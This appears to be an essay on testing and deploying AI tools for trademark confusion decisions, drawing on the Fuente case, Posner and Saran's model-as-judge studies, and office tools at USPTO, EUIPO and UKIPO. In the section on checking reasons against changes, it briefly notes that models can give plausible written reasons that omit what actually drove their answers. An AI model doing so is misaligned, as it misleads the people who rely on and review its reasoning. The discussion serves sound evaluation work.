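An evaluator should run the same file several times before changing anything in it. Posner and Saran cite an experiment in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which of two parties should win invented disputes. Some of the models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Those models are old, but repeating the run takes little effort, and without it an evaluator can't tell a reaction to new wording from ordinary variation.

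The next test is to reword the question without changing its legal content. "Is confusion likely?" and "Would buyers probably think the goods come from the same or linked firms?" mean the same thing, but "Could buyers be confused?" lowers the standard from probability to possibility. It is easy to change the legal content by mistake when a model writes the variants. *Prompting from the bench* kept the literal content of its questions as constant as possible. It contrasts this with a study by Choi, who had Claude 3.5 paraphrase the whole scenario and sometimes got more substantial changes.

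The evaluator can also change the order of the parties by putting Vaporous's brief before Fuente's or swapping the labels "Party A" and "Party B". But the file must still show that Fuente registered first. Priority is a legal fact, so reversing it would create a different case.

Suppose a model gives different answers on 4 per cent of files when it is given the same input twice, and on 19 per cent when the order of the briefs is reversed. Most of the changes in the second case are due to the order, so a firm's chances would depend partly on whose brief the office uploaded first. Averaging the answers from both orders would remove the advantage of going first, but would not show which answer was better.

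### Changing one fact at a time

The evaluator now changes a fact that should affect the answer and, separately, one that should not. As with the Penn State shirts, the evaluator records the expected results first. These expected results have to come from legal rules, because no tribunal has ruled on the altered cases.

| Version | Change to the *Fuente* record | Expected probability of confusion |
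|---|---|---|
| Family firm | Describe Fuente as a multinational tobacco company | Same as the original |
| Smaller circle | Shrink the circle in stages from a fifth of the figure to a speck | Rises |
| Plain X | Replace the figure with the letter X in plain text | Rises sharply |
| Limited application | Use plain X, and limit the application to vapes sold only in licensed cannabis shops | Lower than for plain X |
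| Limited sales | Use plain X, keep the application unlimited, and add evidence that Vaporous sells only in licensed cannabis shops | Same as for plain X |

The last two versions contain nearly the same words about cannabis shops, but in one the words limit what Vaporous could register, while in the other they only describe its current business, which it could change after registration. In the real case, Vaporous also argued from current business practice, pointing out that Fuente's cigars often sell out quickly and are hard to find. The Federal Circuit replied that it would be legal error to replace the broad wording of an application or registration with the firms' narrower practices, unless a binding agreement limited them.

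Both versions start from the plain X because the original figure already has a low probability of confusion, which leaves little room for the probability to fall. Suppose a model gives 0.15 for the original, 0.90 for the plain X, 0.70 for the limited application and 0.72 for the limited sales. It has responded correctly to the mark and to the limit in the application, but the sales evidence lowered its estimate by almost as much as that limit did, so it is probably reacting to the mention of cannabis shops wherever it appears.

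If the prompt asks for a decision in an infringement suit, where actual sales count, the model's answer should also drop in the last version. A model that ignores the sales evidence in both settings has not learned the difference between them.

Human decision-makers can also fail this test. In the KIST dispute, the Board linked the name to a kiss because a picture of lips sometimes appeared beside it. IP Update's *Likelihood of confusion* reports that the Federal Circuit responded that KIST was not a design mark and that the bottles in its example had no lips on them. An evaluator can test a model for the same mistake by adding and removing the lips in the advertising while leaving the application for plain KIST unchanged.

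One altered case is weak evidence, so the evaluator should repeat the test across many disputes and report two rates. The first is how often a relevant change moves the answer in the right direction. The second is how often an irrelevant change moves the answer by more than rerunning the unchanged case does. Both are needed because a model that gives every version the same answer would have a perfect second rate even though it missed every relevant change.

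If a model still finds no likelihood of confusion after both marks are replaced with a plain X, it may have recognised the dispute. Renaming the parties should show whether it did, because a changed answer would probably mean the model was relying on its memory of the ruling.

### Checking the reasons against the changes

The altered cases also help check the model's written reasons. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* summarises a lecture in which the law professor Eric Posner warned that a model can produce plausible legal arguments that may not be the real basis for its answers. If describing Fuente as a multinational changes the model's answer, but its written reasons cover only the circle and the sound of the marks, then they omit a fact that affected the answer.

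The opposite failure is a stated reason that doesn't affect the conclusion, as when a drafting tool discusses coexistence but its conclusion never changes with the evidence of it. But if removing the evidence that cigar buyers are careful doesn't change the conclusion, the case may have two reasons, each sufficient on its own. The evaluator should therefore remove the evidence for the second reason alone, and then for both together, before deciding that the first has no effect.

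Fuente complained that the Board had ignored evidence, and the Federal Circuit answered that failing to discuss every piece of evidence doesn't prove that a tribunal overlooked it. A model's failure to mention evidence doesn't prove that the model overlooked it either, but an evaluator can check by changing the evidence and running the case again, which a court can't do with a tribunal.

A reviewer can spot some failures from the stated reasons alone. In *Apex Bank*, which concerned ASPIRE BANK and the earlier credit-card mark ASPIRE, the Board treated banking and credit cards as highly similar services. But when it counted other firms' ASPIRE marks, it looked only at credit cards. As IP Update explains, the Federal Circuit sent the case back because the Board had to view the services consistently across factors. A reviewer can check a model's draft for the same inconsistency.

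A model may also apply a legal maxim at the wrong point. Fuente relied on the principle that a finding of confusion requires less similarity between the marks when the goods are closely related. The court called this argument circular because Fuente had already assumed some confusing similarity. The case was decided on what buyers would see in the figure, so a draft should explain that before it cites the principle and finds confusion.

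### Experiments with models as judges

The most detailed experiments of this kind come from outside trademark law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. A military commander had supported an army that committed war crimes, and the question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes. The precedent included with the case required this proof in half the versions but not in the others. The commander was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal.

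*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compares GPT-4o's decisions with those of judges. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, but it influenced the judges, who gave little weight to the precedent. GPT-4o followed the precedent and gave little weight to the defendant's character. Law students did the same in a separate experiment, so the paper compares the model with students. Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o act more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as irrelevant.

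The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared a rule with a standard by reusing an experiment that Klerman and Spamann ran with 61 federal judges. In the case, a woman was badly hurt in a car her friend was driving, with $750,000 in pain and suffering damages. Kansas law capped these damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. Judges sitting in Wyoming had to follow a rule that applied the law of the state where the accident happened. Those in South Dakota had to follow a standard that applied the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to mean the state where both friends lived. The experiment also varied the place of the accident and which friend was more sympathetic, giving eight versions.

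GPT-5 decided each of the eight versions 25 times and gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs. The judges gave that answer 52 per cent of the time, but unequal numbers of judges received each version. Counting the versions equally, as for GPT-5, raises the judges' figure to 61 per cent, with about 77 per cent under the rule and 45 per cent under the standard. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5.

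Posner and Saran tested seven other models. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 per cent, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (92), GPT-4o (90), o4-mini (79), Llama 4 Maverick (75), and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 (50 each). GPT-4.1 was right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the friends lived. It would have scored 100 per cent if Posner and Saran had tested only South Dakota.

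GPT-5's perfect score should also be read with caution. As Posner and Saran acknowledge, 200 runs of one model are not like 200 judges, and the runs cover only eight versions of one dispute. The designers also chose which answer counted as correct, and Posner and Saran doubt that the South Dakota standard allows only one result. One judge applied Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all in Kansas, and they think this may have been a legitimate use of the standard. If so, GPT-5 chose the same one of two defensible answers 100 times out of 100.

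Likelihood of confusion in trademark law is a standard, and two careful panels can differ over it without either misapplying the law. A model that always resolves the same doubt in the same way will look very reliable in repeat runs, but those runs cannot show whether the case could reasonably have been decided either way.

Using several models may not help. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers. The examiners and models agreed where the grading rules prescribed how to mark an answer. Where the rules didn't, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the 26 models matched or came close to the majority's. An office that chose a model for its agreement with most examiners would adopt the majority's reading of every such gap, probably without noticing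 the other reading.

### Whether strict adherence to precedent is a fault

Posner and Saran suspect that the judges sometimes judged well when they departed from the law. In the car-accident experiment, the judges applied the Kansas limit on damages in 31 per cent of cases, although it should have applied in 46 per cent on the designers' reading of the law. The gap was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard. This pattern would make sense if judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her damages, and acted on that view mainly where the law gave them discretion. The judges took part in 2017 and 2018, and the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the limit as unconstitutional in 2019.

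Trademark law has also changed because judges rejected an established approach. Without the reversal in *DuPont*, a system that only repeated the Board's earlier reasoning would have kept refusing to register RALLY. Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object on political grounds to using models to determine a law's ordinary meaning. They argue that this replaces a judge's decision with a prediction of many people's subjective views, and so cuts off human discretion.

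But the experiments don't show that the judges' departures were wise. A commander's remorse after a war doesn't change what prosecutors must prove about his conduct during it. In the car-accident case, Posner and Saran think some judges may have been mistaken about where the injured woman lived. An answer is also no worse because law students would give it, since they may lack experience but may still be right on a narrow question of precedent.

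The objection to strictness is weakest at a trademark office, because examiners and the Board have no authority to disregard the Federal Circuit. An applicant who lost because an official disliked a precedent would have good grounds for appeal. A model could also depart from precedent in thousands of files before anyone noticed, whereas a judge who does so acts in one case and under her own name.

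A model is too strict when it treats an open question as settled by precedent. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) makes a similar point about US appeals judge Kevin Newsom's use of ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping". It argues that asking a model for a term's ordinary meaning assumes there is one correct answer, and that most critics have questioned only whether models can provide it.

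*Fuente* contains questions of both kinds. Precedent requires the Board to compare the figure as it appears in the application and to read the lists of goods as written, and a model should follow those rules every time. No precedent determines whether buyers see a letter or a person, and the version with the shrinking circle tests how a model handles that question. The model's estimated probability of confusion should rise gradually as the head gets smaller. If it jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 between one size and the next, the model is applying a rule about head size that no court has made, and an applicant whose circle fell just below the line would lose because of it.

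## Putting a tool to work in a trademark office

A model that passes every test on altered cases can still cause problems once an office adopts it, because examiners work differently when they have a tool to consult. How much their work changes depends on what the tool shows them.

### Four roles and the target in each

Suppose the examiner opens the MORNDALE file and finds that a tool has already processed it.

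| Role of the tool | What the examiner sees | What the tool's output is built to match |
|---|---|---|
| Search | MORNVALE, in a list of earlier marks | Marks that examiners cited in the past |
| Retrieval of past decisions | An older decision that found tea and coffee similar | The office's own rulings |
| Risk score | "82 per cent" beside MORNVALE | Usually examiners' refusals |
| Draft decision | A refusal, ready to sign | Past refusals, unless the developer sets another standard |

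None of these targets measures how shoppers perceive marks. Katyal and Kesari write that commercial search engines model how people in the trademark office reach decisions, rather than whether a mark objectively fails the test, because no objective truth exists on that question. Their description of the engines is fair, but the claim about objective truth goes too far, since clear cases do have right answers.

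The further down the table a tool is, the less of the work the examiner does herself. With a list of marks, she still has to make the comparison. A retrieved decision gives her a comparison that a colleague made, a score gives her a conclusion without reasons, and a draft gives her a conclusion with reasons. But a search tool's mistakes are the hardest to notice, because if the tool leaves out MORNVALE, nothing in the results shows the examiner that it is missing.

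### The US office's tools

The US office started by using AI to prepare files. In March 2026 it released Class ACT, an AI agent that assigns each application an international class of goods or services, codes for the elements of any design, and "pseudo marks", alternative spellings that help a search find an oddly spelled name. According to the USPTO (2026), this work used to take five months, and staff still review the output. The agent had processed 250,000 applications by that summer, when the office published *Head of the class*, its account of the AI rollout.

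Class ACT affects which earlier marks other examiners find, although it doesn't judge confusion. If the tool coded the Vaporous figure as a person and not as a letter, an examiner who searched by code for marks resembling an X would miss it. An image search might still find it. In April 2026 the office added a test version of image search to its public search system, using technology from the data company Clarivate (2026). The USPTO's *Trademark search system updates* advises using image search and design codes together because they may return different marks.

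Since 1 July 2026, all examining attorneys have also had access to Scout, a language model tool that summarises information, analyses data, researches topics and drafts text. In March, only a quarter of trademark staff could use the chatbot on the same platform, according to slides from the USPTO (2026). The office says examining attorneys lead and tools support them. Scout is still hard to place in the table, because an examiner can ask a general chatbot like it for a summary of the file, a list of similar rulings or an opinion on MORNDALE. If she asks for an opinion, it may match a target that nobody at the office chose.

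The office has asked suppliers for more specialised tools. USPTO's *Examination and Attorney Assistant Examination Quality Review* (2026), a request for information from April, covers suggested search strategies, automatic checks for legal problems, and web searches for evidence that supports refusals. These web searches could bias decisions. If a tool finds ten firms that sell tea and coffee under one brand but doesn't look for firms that sell only one of them, the examiner sees only the evidence that the goods are related.

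The same request covers help with drafting and reviewing office actions, according to Govly's *USPTO Seeks FedRAMP-Certified AI/ML Solutions for Trademark Examination Quality Review* (2026). The office was more cautious with patents. Snell & Wilmer's *Inside the USPTO’s AI Rollout* (2026) reports that patent examiners could not yet use generative AI for official examination that April.

### Tools in the EU and the UK

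The EU office relies more on retrieval. *IP LET Forum 2025*, a presentation by an official at the office (Bhartiya, 2025), describes two tools for examiners drafting opposition decisions. One finds past comparisons of similar goods and services. The other finds decisions about signs similar in text, sound or appearance to the two in dispute. The examiner reviews the results and remains responsible for the decision.

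Slides that EUIPO presented in 2022 show how the tool compares goods. To compare kefir with jam, for example, it first searches for past decisions on exactly those goods, then for pairs with similar meanings, such as yoghurt and preserved fruits, and predicts an outcome from what it finds.

The slides also quote one examiner's remark that the predictions were "more than 90% accurate" in the examiner's own cases. They give neither the number of cases nor a baseline, such as the share in which examiners find goods similar. If the examiner saw each prediction before deciding, some of the agreement may have come from following it. The only tests the slides report are of a different tool, which looks for faults in images of designs. Its results were over 70 per cent correct in one round and over 50 per cent in another.

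*EUIPO announces its approach to AI*, a bulletin from the law firm Boult Wade Tennant, reports that the office had no tool for generating whole decisions. That may partly change, since Nurton's *Transformation of IP Offices through responsible use of AI* describes a strategy that includes AI help with early drafts.

Applicants have had their own tool, Early TM Screening, since November 2025. They enter a proposed mark and its goods, and the tool searches for earlier EU marks, company names and domain names, as well as other grounds for refusal. The results are for information only, according to *EUIPO launches new AI-powered screening tool* (2025) by CITMA, the UK's professional body for trademark attorneys.

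The tool is meant to label each of the applicant's goods as identical, similar or dissimilar to those of the earlier mark. A lawyer who tried it soon after the launch found these comparisons unreliable, and often the tool couldn't make one at all, according to Katten's *Early TM Screening*. That was one person's trial of a new product, and the office may have improved it since. If the comparison failed, the roaster would learn that MORNVALE exists but not whether the office is likely to treat tea as similar to coffee.

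The UK Intellectual Property Office is unusually clear that its equivalent tool is meant to match an examiner's opinion. The office's *Check if you could register your trade mark tool* explains that examiners attach to an application any earlier marks that might give rise to an objection. The office scores its image search by how often one of those marks appears among the first 5 or 50 results, which it describes as a measure of how close the model comes to that opinion. About 220,000 image marks were available for the test, a fifth of the 1.1 million in its data.

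The office estimates that the tool supports about 20 per cent of filings, because it gets 3,000 visits a month and the office receives 14,400 applications. But one applicant may visit several times, and some visitors never apply.

### INTA's advice on the confusion test

The International Trademark Association (INTA), which represents mark owners and their lawyers, hired FTI Consulting to study how AI could help trademark offices assess likelihood of confusion. INTA's *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Likelihood of Confusion Analysis* (2026) states that the association knew of no office with a fully integrated AI system for this purpose. It recommends using AI to assist examiners, who would still do the legal reasoning and make the decision. INTA's *AI and Trademarks* (2026), which introduces a podcast about the study, says the study argues neither for nor against AI, although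 the study does call the time "ripe" for offices to consider using more AI.

INTA uses the *DuPont* factors as its example and describes them as a sliding scale on which no factor outweighs any other. A developer should not turn that description into a formula with thirteen equal weights, because that formula would fit neither the *DuPont* decision nor the Board's practice.

According to the study, examiners draw on their life experience as well as the evidence. An examiner may know from experience how people order coffee in a noisy café, but the file won't record that she used this knowledge, so a model trained on her decisions would receive only the result.

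### Search engines in 2019 and 2020

Before buying a search tool, an office can test it on marks its own examiners have refused. Katyal and Kesari did this with 115 names the US office had refused for likelihood of confusion. They ran each name through the basic search of five engines and checked whether the results included the earlier marks the examiners had cited. One of the five was TESS, the office's public search system at the time.

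| Engine | Cited marks found (recall) | Results that were cited marks (precision) | Results to read for each cited mark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrademarkNow | 69.1% | 6.3% | 16 |
| Markify | 61.0% | 0.7% | 145 |
| Corsearch | 37.0% | 2.8% | 36 |
| TESS | 14.6% | 0.7% | 153 |
| Trademarkia | 10.6% | 4.9% | 21 |

Markify, which funded the study, found nearly as many cited marks as TrademarkNow but returned about nine times as many results for each one. A lawyer who must not miss anything might accept the extra reading, but an examiner with a daily quota might not.

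Katyal and Kesari write that every private engine had higher recall than TESS, but their own figures show that Trademarkia's was lower. Trademarkia's reported precision of 4.9 per cent is also doubtful. The recall figures all fit a total of 246 cited marks, which would mean that Trademarkia found 26 of them. It returned about 8,000 results, so its precision should be about 0.3 per cent.

The test could also have favoured engines trained on the same refusals. Markify said it had based its algorithm on more than 8,000 official findings that two marks were confusingly similar, and Katyal and Kesari could not check whether any engine's training data included their 115 names. An experienced searcher could probably have found more with TESS than a basic search did.

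A copy of the article appeared online in 2026, but Katyal and Kesari collected the names in 2019 and finished searching in 2020. The US office has since replaced TESS, and the results are weak evidence of how the four companies' current products perform. The method is still sound if the evaluator uses refusals issued after the engine's last update.

### How agreement feeds on itself

The same kind of test becomes misleading once examiners use the tool, because the tool then influences their decisions. Suppose an office receives many pairs of marks like MORNDALE and MORNVALE, and examiners working without a tool refuse 60 per cent of them. The office then introduces a tool that shows how examiners usually decided similar cases.

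Most past decisions on these pairs of marks were refusals, so the tool displays a refusal for each one. Half of the examiners follow it. The other half decide for themselves and still refuse 60 per cent, so the office now refuses 80 per cent overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6).

The new decisions go into the database, so refusals now make up a larger majority of it. Managers see that examiners' decisions match the tool's suggestion 80 per cent of the time, up from 60 per cent before examiners could see the suggestion. The managers take the increase as a sign of the tool's quality, and more examiners start to trust it. When three-quarters of examiners follow the tool, the refusal rate reaches 90 per cent.

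| | Before the tool | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners who follow the tool | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Pairs refused | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Decisions that match the tool's suggestion | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Correct decisions, if the pairs are confusing | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Correct decisions, if they are not | 40% | 20% | 10% |

Examiners' agreement with the tool rises by the same amount whether their decisions are getting better or worse. They also agree with each other more often. Two examiners given the same file would have reached the same result 52 per cent of the time before the tool (0.6² + 0.4²) and 82 per cent of the time in the second year.

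This can happen without retraining, because a retrieval tool changes as soon as new decisions enter its database. It can also happen through retraining. One of EUIPO's 2022 slides, shown after the part on design images, shows an examiner validating the AI's result and the system recording that result to learn from it. Validation will catch obvious mistakes, but if an examiner accepts a doubtful suggestion because it looks plausible, the system records it as correct.

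Keeping a person in charge of the final decision doesn't prevent the loop either, since a person made every decision in the example. Changing what the tool displays helps more. If the tool showed one past decision picked at random, and half of the examiners copied it, the refusal rate would stay at about 60 per cent. The database would still contain fewer independent judgments than entries, because half of the new entries would be copies.

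Katyal and Kesari describe a wider loop that includes applicants. Search engines learn from the office's decisions, and applicants use the engines to choose names. The office adapts to the new mix of applications, and the engines retrain on its latest decisions. Katyal and Kesari expect this contest to improve the quality of marks and decisions, ideally by gradually eliminating the easy cases. It could well reduce the number of hopeless applications. But if the office and the engines make the same mistake about what confuses shoppers, the contest won't correct it, because neither uses evidence from shoppers.

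### Whether anyone can measure consistency

Trademark offices hope that AI will make their decisions more consistent. In *INTA report on AI and likely confusion analysis*, Tushnet (2026) reports that a panellist at the study's launch suggested AI might change how consistent the public thinks an office is more than it changes the office's decisions. Tushnet explains that there is no truly objective measure of what is right, or even of what is consistent. Using a machine could therefore deflect applicants' complaints or appear to refute them.

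An office can measure one narrow kind of consistency by giving the same file to two examiners. But applicants usually complain about inconsistent results across different files, like the brewer who pointed to other WOODY beer marks on the register. Judging such a complaint requires deciding whether the cases are similar enough to require the same result, and examiners can disagree about that just as they disagree about confusion. Tushnet's point therefore holds for the most common complaints.

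Surveys of applicants measure only how consistent an office seems. In EUIPO's *Customer Experience Survey* (2026), 76 per cent of customers agreed that opposition decisions were predictable, up from 72 per cent in 2025. But the 2026 questionnaire removed the neutral answer, which forced people without a clear opinion to choose a side. That change alone could have caused the whole increase.

The panellist also suggested that an AI system could truly ignore the Board's non-precedential opinions, which people find hard to do. A developer could easily leave these opinions out of a retrieval tool, but a model trained on all the Board's opinions could not ignore them in the same way, because they make up most of its training data.

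### Safeguards and their costs

The office can measure how much a tool changes decisions by having examiners decide a random share of files without it. Suppose it withholds the tool from 500 of 10,000 files, and the tool normally saves 20 minutes a file. The check adds about 167 hours to examiners' work. If examiners refuse 14 per cent of the 500 for likelihood of confusion, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The office would notice a difference if the refusal rate with the tool were 18 per cent, but not if it were 15 per cent.

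A difference in refusal rates doesn't show which group of decisions is better. To find out, the office would need a panel that hasn't seen the tool's output to review a sample from both groups. The 500 decisions also provide cleaner labels for future training, but examiners who have used the tool for months may still be influenced by it on files where it is switched off. Some applicants may object that their files received less help. The office could reduce that unfairness by having the examiner record her decision before opening the tool, then letting her change it. This would give up the time the tool saves but keep a record of both her first answer and her final one.

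Ordinary quality checks are cheaper, but they would probably miss the problem. The USPTO (2025) reported that 96.0 per cent of first office actions and 98.8 per cent of final decisions met its standards in one quarter. Yet Frakes and Wasserman found that examiners differ widely in how often they approve marks. Both can be true if reviewers check whether a decision is defensible, because a refusal and an approval of the same close case may both pass. If the office used the same AI system to draft and review office actions, the review could also miss errors the system made in drafting.

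People outside the examining group decide appeals, so reversals are a more independent check. The office should record whether the examiner used a tool and which version, then compare reversal rates. The main difficulty is the small number of appeals. The Board decided 219 in 2023, which gives the reversal rate a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points, and dividing those appeals into files with and without the tool would increase it.

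Appeals become a weaker check if the appeal body adopts the same tools. EUIPO's *Boards of Appeal Action Plan 2026-2030* proposes that the boards use AI for legal research, drafting help and consistency checks, and take part in the office's wider AI projects. If an examiner and an appeal board see the same retrieved decisions, reversals could fall because both followed the same mistaken line of cases. The boards could guard against this by deciding some appeals without the tool.

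The office should test its tool again after each new precedent. A retrieval tool might continue to show the Board's KIST ruling as an example of dissimilar marks after the Federal Circuit had reversed it. Someone has to link each decision to its later history and remove or flag the ones that no longer hold. The office should also keep a fixed set of altered cases, like those based on *Fuente*, and rerun it whenever the law changes or a supplier changes the underlying model. Lawyers have to write the expected answers and update them when the law changes, so this testing is slower and more expensive than automatic scoring.

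The UK office adds newly published marks to its tool every night and checks the tool's performance every month. The nightly updates don't include new legal rules, and a monthly score based on examiners' citations would reflect a change in the law only after examiners had changed what they cite.

### Applicants who adjust a mark until the warning stops

An applicant who drops MORNDALE after a warning and chooses an unrelated name is using the screening tool as intended. The problem arises when an applicant tries MORNDAYLE, MAWNDALE and MORN-DAIL until the tool no longer finds MORNVALE, even though these names still sound much like MORNDALE when a customer orders aloud.

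Repeated attempts favour the applicant. If a tool misses each confusing variant 10 per cent of the time, and its misses are independent, an applicant who tries ten variants has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice, the misses are probably related, since a tool that detects one spelling is likely to detect others, which would lower the figure. An applicant who learns which kinds of change the tool misses could do better than by trying variants at random.

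The risk increases when examiners rely on software similar to the applicant's. According to Kangxin's *EUIPO launches new AI-powered tool to screen trade marks before filing*, a repost of the office's announcement, EUIPO wants to give users tools similar to those its examiners use. Such tools help a small firm avoid wasting a fee, but a name adjusted to pass the applicant's tool may pass the examiner's for the same reason.

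No published figures show how common this is, but some evidence suggests that people already apply speculatively. Law360's *AI, Bulk TM Apps Might Be Spurring Intent-To-Use Increase* reports that a growing share of US applications cover marks not yet in use. Attorneys link the trend to AI tools and to lawyers who file many applications at once to see which succeed.

An office can test its tool for this weakness by taking pairs of marks in which examiners refused the later one, respelling that mark without changing its sound or meaning, and counting how often the warning disappears. It can also look for an unusual number of applications with scores just below the warning level and send a sample of them to examiners who cannot see the scores. If the office publishes the threshold for refusal, applicants can challenge it, but they also learn how far they need to lower a score.

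If an office logged searches, it could see directly whether someone had tried fifteen spellings before filing. But people search for names they haven't announced, and Katten advises against using Early TM Screening for confidential or strategic marks because the tool doesn't expressly promise secrecy. Keeping logs would make that concern worse. The UK tool lets people search anonymously and stores no identifying data, so the office can't connect an application to earlier searches.

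Even when applicants use a screening tool honestly, their use can distort the office's measure of how well it works. Suppose 100 intended names conflict with earlier marks, and the tool would catch 70 of them. If every applicant used it and half of those warned gave up their names, 65 conflicting applications would remain, and the tool would catch only 35 of them. Its measured hit rate would fall from 70 to 54 per cent, although the tool had not changed. If only a fifth of applicants used it, the rate would fall to about 68 per cent. An office that saw the larger drop might retrain a tool that was working well, so it should also run each version on a fixed set of applications filed before applicants had the tool.
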